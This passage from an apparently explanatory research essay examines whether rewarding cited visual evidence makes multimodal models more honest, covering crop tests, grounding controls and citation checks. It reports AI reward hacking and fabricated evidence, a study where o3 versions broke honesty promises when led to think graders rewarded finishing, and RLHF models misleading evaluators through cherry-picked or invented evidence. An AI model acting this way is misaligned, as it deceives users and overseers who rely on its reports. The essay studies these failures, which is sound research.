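Keywords might have helped on charts, where the right words are often the labels and numbers needed for the answer. The judge might have failed on questions that the model had to either answer or refuse. Testing these two untested combinations would show whether the checker or the task made the difference.

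On charts, Qwen3-VL-235B both gave the reward and measured the result, with a different prompt for each. According to one appendix, the evaluating judge never took part in training, but that is true only for the questions the model had to answer or refuse. The hacking rate on charts could therefore have fallen because the model became more honest or because it learned to write what Qwen3-VL-235B accepts. The drop is also small, at 1.5 points. The paper doesn't give the size of the chart test, but with 320 questions, that would be about five replies.

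The hacking rates also don't measure how often either reward led to fabricated evidence. The judge's instructions define hacking as ignoring the question, refusing unnecessarily, falling back on a stock refusal, being too cautious to be useful, or aiming to look safe at the expense of the task. This definition doesn't include inventing evidence, so a helpful reply that cites a nonexistent neon sign could count as free of hacking. The paper itself opens with such a case, a chart example in which a model gets a high reward for a right answer with fabricated visual evidence.

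The paper's other main claim is that reinforcement learning creates new failures. Its evidence is the hacking rate among replies that score higher on the training reward than the model's reply from before reinforcement learning. In several settings, this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, so the reward was favouring bad replies. But the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier reply was just as bad, so some of these failures may predate reinforcement learning.

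The study does support a narrower warning. A simple check on words can reward something that has little to do with evidence, and optimizing for it may make a model worse.

### Testing a model trained for better crops

The model that Liu and colleagues trained to make small, sufficient crops gives a better test, because they examined it in several ways.

GPT-4o, the human annotators and Gemini 3.1 Pro all preferred the new model's crops to Pixel-Reasoner's. On V\* Bench, Gemini rated 61% of the new model's crops relevant and 70% sufficient, compared with 25% and 46% for Pixel-Reasoner. In a sample from HR-Bench 8K, which has larger photos, people rated 58% of the new model's crops sufficient, compared with 37% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Across relevance and sufficiency on three benchmarks, people rated the new model's crops higher overall than GPT-4o did in five of six cases (the exception was sufficiency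 on V\* Bench), so there is little sign that the crops appeal to judge models in particular.

The results of altering the evidence are more mixed. The table shows how much accuracy on V\* Bench changed, in percentage points, when the researchers altered the crop or the written reasoning:

| Alteration | Pixel-Reasoner | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from the wrong place | −1.64 (p = 0.38) | −3.66 (p = 0.016) |
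| Crop replaced with noise | +0.55 (p = 1.00) | −3.14 (p = 0.07) |
| Evidence masked inside the crop | −1.09 (p = 0.63) | −2.62 (p = 0.13) |
| Mistake inserted in the text | −8.20 (p = 0.0001) | −17.80 (p < 0.0001) |

All three ways of spoiling the crop now lower accuracy, but by only seven, six and five questions out of 191, and only the drop in the wrong-place test is statistically significant. On HR-Bench, which has many more questions, wrong crops lowered accuracy by 0.6 points at 4K and 1.7 points at 8K, and neither drop was significant. The effect was clearer on questions about a single object, where accuracy fell by about 2 points at both sizes. The model's crops also improved most on those questions, as we'd expect if it uses a crop when the crop is good.

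In the wrong-place test, the crop still has only about a fifth of the effect of the text (3.66 / 17.80 = 0.21), almost the same ratio as for Pixel-Reasoner (1.64 / 8.20 = 0.20). So the new model's answers depend more on both the text and the crop than Pixel-Reasoner's do, with no shift from text towards images.

That isn't necessarily a failure of honesty. People read the text, and when the answer depends on it more, the text is less likely to be a justification added afterward. The important question is whether the text depends on the crop. The experiment can't show that, because the researchers held the text fixed and left the full photo in the input.

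Better crops didn't reliably bring better answers either. On HR-Bench 8K, GPT-4o judged the new model's crops sufficient 45% of the time, compared with 26% for DeepEyes, but the two models' accuracy was nearly equal (71.3% and 70.8%). On the 4K version, the new model's crops were again more often sufficient, but its accuracy was lower (72.5%, compared with 76.3% for DeepEyes). However, a model that gets a question wrong but points to exactly what misled it is still being honest, and its reader has a chance to notice the mistake.

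Liu and colleagues didn't test the other two predictions, but results from earlier sections bear on them. CodeV rarely acknowledged a target that a crop contained, so its reward evidently didn't make its unrewarded descriptions as good as its crops. The model that Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned to refuse blank images still gave mirage replies for most wrong images, so it hadn't learned a general habit of admitting that evidence was missing. That model learned from examples instead of a reward, so it's only indirect evidence about rewards.

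### When random regions work as well

Rising accuracy has misled researchers before. Around 2019, two methods called HINT and SCR trained models to base their answers on the parts of an image that people considered relevant. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a test whose common answers differ from those in the training questions. If most bananas in the training questions are yellow, for instance, the test might contain mostly green ones. A model that relies on the common training answers does badly on this test, so the new models seemed to be using the relevant parts of the image.

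Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the importance scores, so that the model learned to rely on whatever people had considered irrelevant. In another they assigned the scores at random:

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
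| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The relevant regions made no measurable difference to accuracy. The versions also tended to get the same questions right, with about 90% overlap between the version that used relevant regions and the others.

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as *regularization*, meaning that the extra training objective kept the model from fitting its training questions too closely. With HINT, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. The model partly lost its bias toward answers that were common in training, which helps when the test has different common answers. On an ordinary test, where that bias is still useful, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To check their explanation, the researchers dropped the regions and penalised the model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong.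 Doing this on 1% of the data was enough to reach 48.9% accuracy.

Models trained on the relevant regions relied on a relevant region more often than the other versions did, but still for only 30% of their right answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. The training improved the answers a lot, but this wasn't because of the evidence, which improved only slightly.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that such experiments did not test the methods fairly. These older models receive a list of objects from a detector instead of pixels, and the detector often misses or misnames things. In the researchers' data, the list contained everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions. If the detector misidentifies a cow as a horse, training the model to rely on that region teaches it to answer "cow" from input that describes a horse.

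They corrected the lists used in training and then tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. The common answers again differed between training and testing. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy compared with a model that had the same lists but no training on regions:

| Method | Ordinary lists | Corrected lists |
|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |
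| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| AttAlign | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |

The quality of the region labels also mattered. When the researchers marked objects as relevant by position alone, more than half of the marked objects were irrelevant. Also requiring the object's identity to match added 0.4 to 2.4 points. Purely random labels would have allowed a more direct comparison with the 2020 result, but relevant regions do seem to help when the input contains the evidence.

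The reply limits the 2020 result, but the control used in 2020 is still needed. TreeVGR, for example, gained 12.4 points on TreeBench when its reward included a score for boxes. Training a second version with the reference boxes shuffled among the photos would show how much of that gain comes from pointing to the right places. If the shuffled version gained as much, that would suggest the boxes act as a regularizer.

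### Learning what the grader wants

A model may produce plausible citations by repeating whatever earned rewards, without representing its checker. But a capable model can also reason about what scores its output and try to satisfy it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking and developed a way to measure it in coding and alignment tasks (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

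Watching the model's ordinary behaviour isn't enough, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So the researchers changed what the model believes about the grader:

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Fine-tune one copy on invented documents which imply that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty.
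3. Fine-tune the other copy on documents that imply the opposite.
4. Give both copies a task that forces a choice, and compare what they do.

The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested. In one case, a model explicitly reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

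The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

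These experiments involved no images, and safety training might change the result, but they show a weakness in the test with a new checker. A reward-seeking model could do well with any checker it expects, even one not used in its training, and cite less carefully when it expects none.

To adapt the method for visual evidence, researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders compare only the positions of boxes, and another copy that graders verify every claim. Both copies would then describe the same shop photos. An honest model would make the same claims in both cases. If the first copy reported neon signs that the second left out, the model's citations would depend on what it had been taught about grading.

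### True evidence that misleads

Even a perfect check that cited evidence is in the input leaves room for dishonesty. GopherCite, a text-only system from DeepMind, illustrates this. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained to answer questions from web pages and quote a passage in support. The system's format ensures that each quote is verbatim, so it can't cite words that aren't in the source. Human raters judged whether the quotes supported the answers, and their preferences provided the reward.

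On ordinary factual questions, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 59.3% of the answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. At least 36.9% of the answers (59.3 − 22.4) were therefore plausible and supported but false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quote was real, and raters accepted that it supported the answer.

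Requiring a quote may have made this worse. It's hard to find a web page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the true answer is hard to support with a quote. Region citations have the same problem when a claim is about something absent from the image. "There is no OPEN sign" has no region to box, so a reward for boxes favors claims that do.

*GopherCite* (2022), a summary for DeepMind's website, suggests letting such a system ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true within an advertisement. That would help with slogans and fiction, but not with cherry-picking, which the researchers' paper also discusses. A system can accurately quote a real study without mentioning that several replications failed.

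The same thing can happen with a photo. Suppose a shop's lights are on and a CLOSED sign hangs on the door. A model answers "open, because the lights are on" and draws an accurate box around the lamp. This justification would pass checks for presence, support and use, because the lamp is lit, is a reason to think the shop is open, and may well have led the model to its answer. But it leaves out the sign, which is the best reason to doubt the answer. If the owner forgot to turn the sign around, the answer is correct, and a reward for correct answers won't catch the omission either.

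A recall term, like the one in TreeVGR's reward, penalises omissions only if annotators marked the missing object. They usually mark evidence *for* the right answer, so they might not have marked the CLOSED sign. Menick and colleagues suggest using a second model to look for evidence against each claim. In the shop example, it could receive the photo and the answer "open", without the justification, and point out anything that suggests the shop is closed. The second model can fabricate evidence too, so its claims need the same checks. If they confirm that the CLOSED sign is there, the first model should have mentioned it.

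Training a model on human approval can encourage it to cite evidence selectively. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The reward imitated people's judgements of such arguments. Other people, who could see the passage, then had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct. Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but on questions it got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Although the researchers had not set out to train the model to mislead, they found from the evaluators' feedback that it defended wrong answers by picking out favourable evidence, making some up, or arguing with subtle fallacies.

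### The case for evidence people can inspect

Rewards for evidence can still be useful. If a model cites a neon OPEN sign but boxes the poster, anyone who looks at the box can see the mistake, whatever led the model to make it. Without the box, they'd have to search the whole photo. On V\* Bench, the crops from the model that Liu and colleagues trained cover about 4% of a photo, so a reader has far less to look through. The researchers argue that this kind of traceability matters even when accuracy doesn't improve.

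GopherCite's quotes do the same for text. When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, the original model, Gopher, wrongly added a third time, in 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a sentence with the dates 1932 and 1980, which a reader can easily compare with the answer. The system could also decline to answer when a separate model scored its best reply too low. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of the factual questions, more than 90% of its answers were plausible and supported, up from 80%. A filter like this means users see fewer badly supported answers, but it doesn't make the model more honest.

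A good checker also reduces the practical difference between a model that has learned to cite honestly and one that has learned only to cite plausibly. If the checker catches nearly every false claim, either model has to cite things that are really in the image to pass. Plausible citations can then be almost as useful as honest ones for establishing what the image contains. But the checker can't ensure that the model used the evidence it cited, or that it left nothing important out, unless it tests for those too.

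Inspection has to be quick enough for people to do it. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had the whole passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and they had only three minutes. A box around one table cell would have been easier to check than an argument drawn from several pages. Readers also have to look at what is in the box, because a box can make a false claim more convincing to someone who doesn't check it, much as red boxes did with judge models.

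How much the model's honesty matters depends on whether the user can check the evidence themselves. If someone wants to know whether this shop is open, they can look at the lamp, and if it's lit, they needn't care whether the model used it. But a user deciding whether to let the model sort the next 10,000 shop photos unsupervised can't look at every lamp, so they need to know what the model does when nobody checks.
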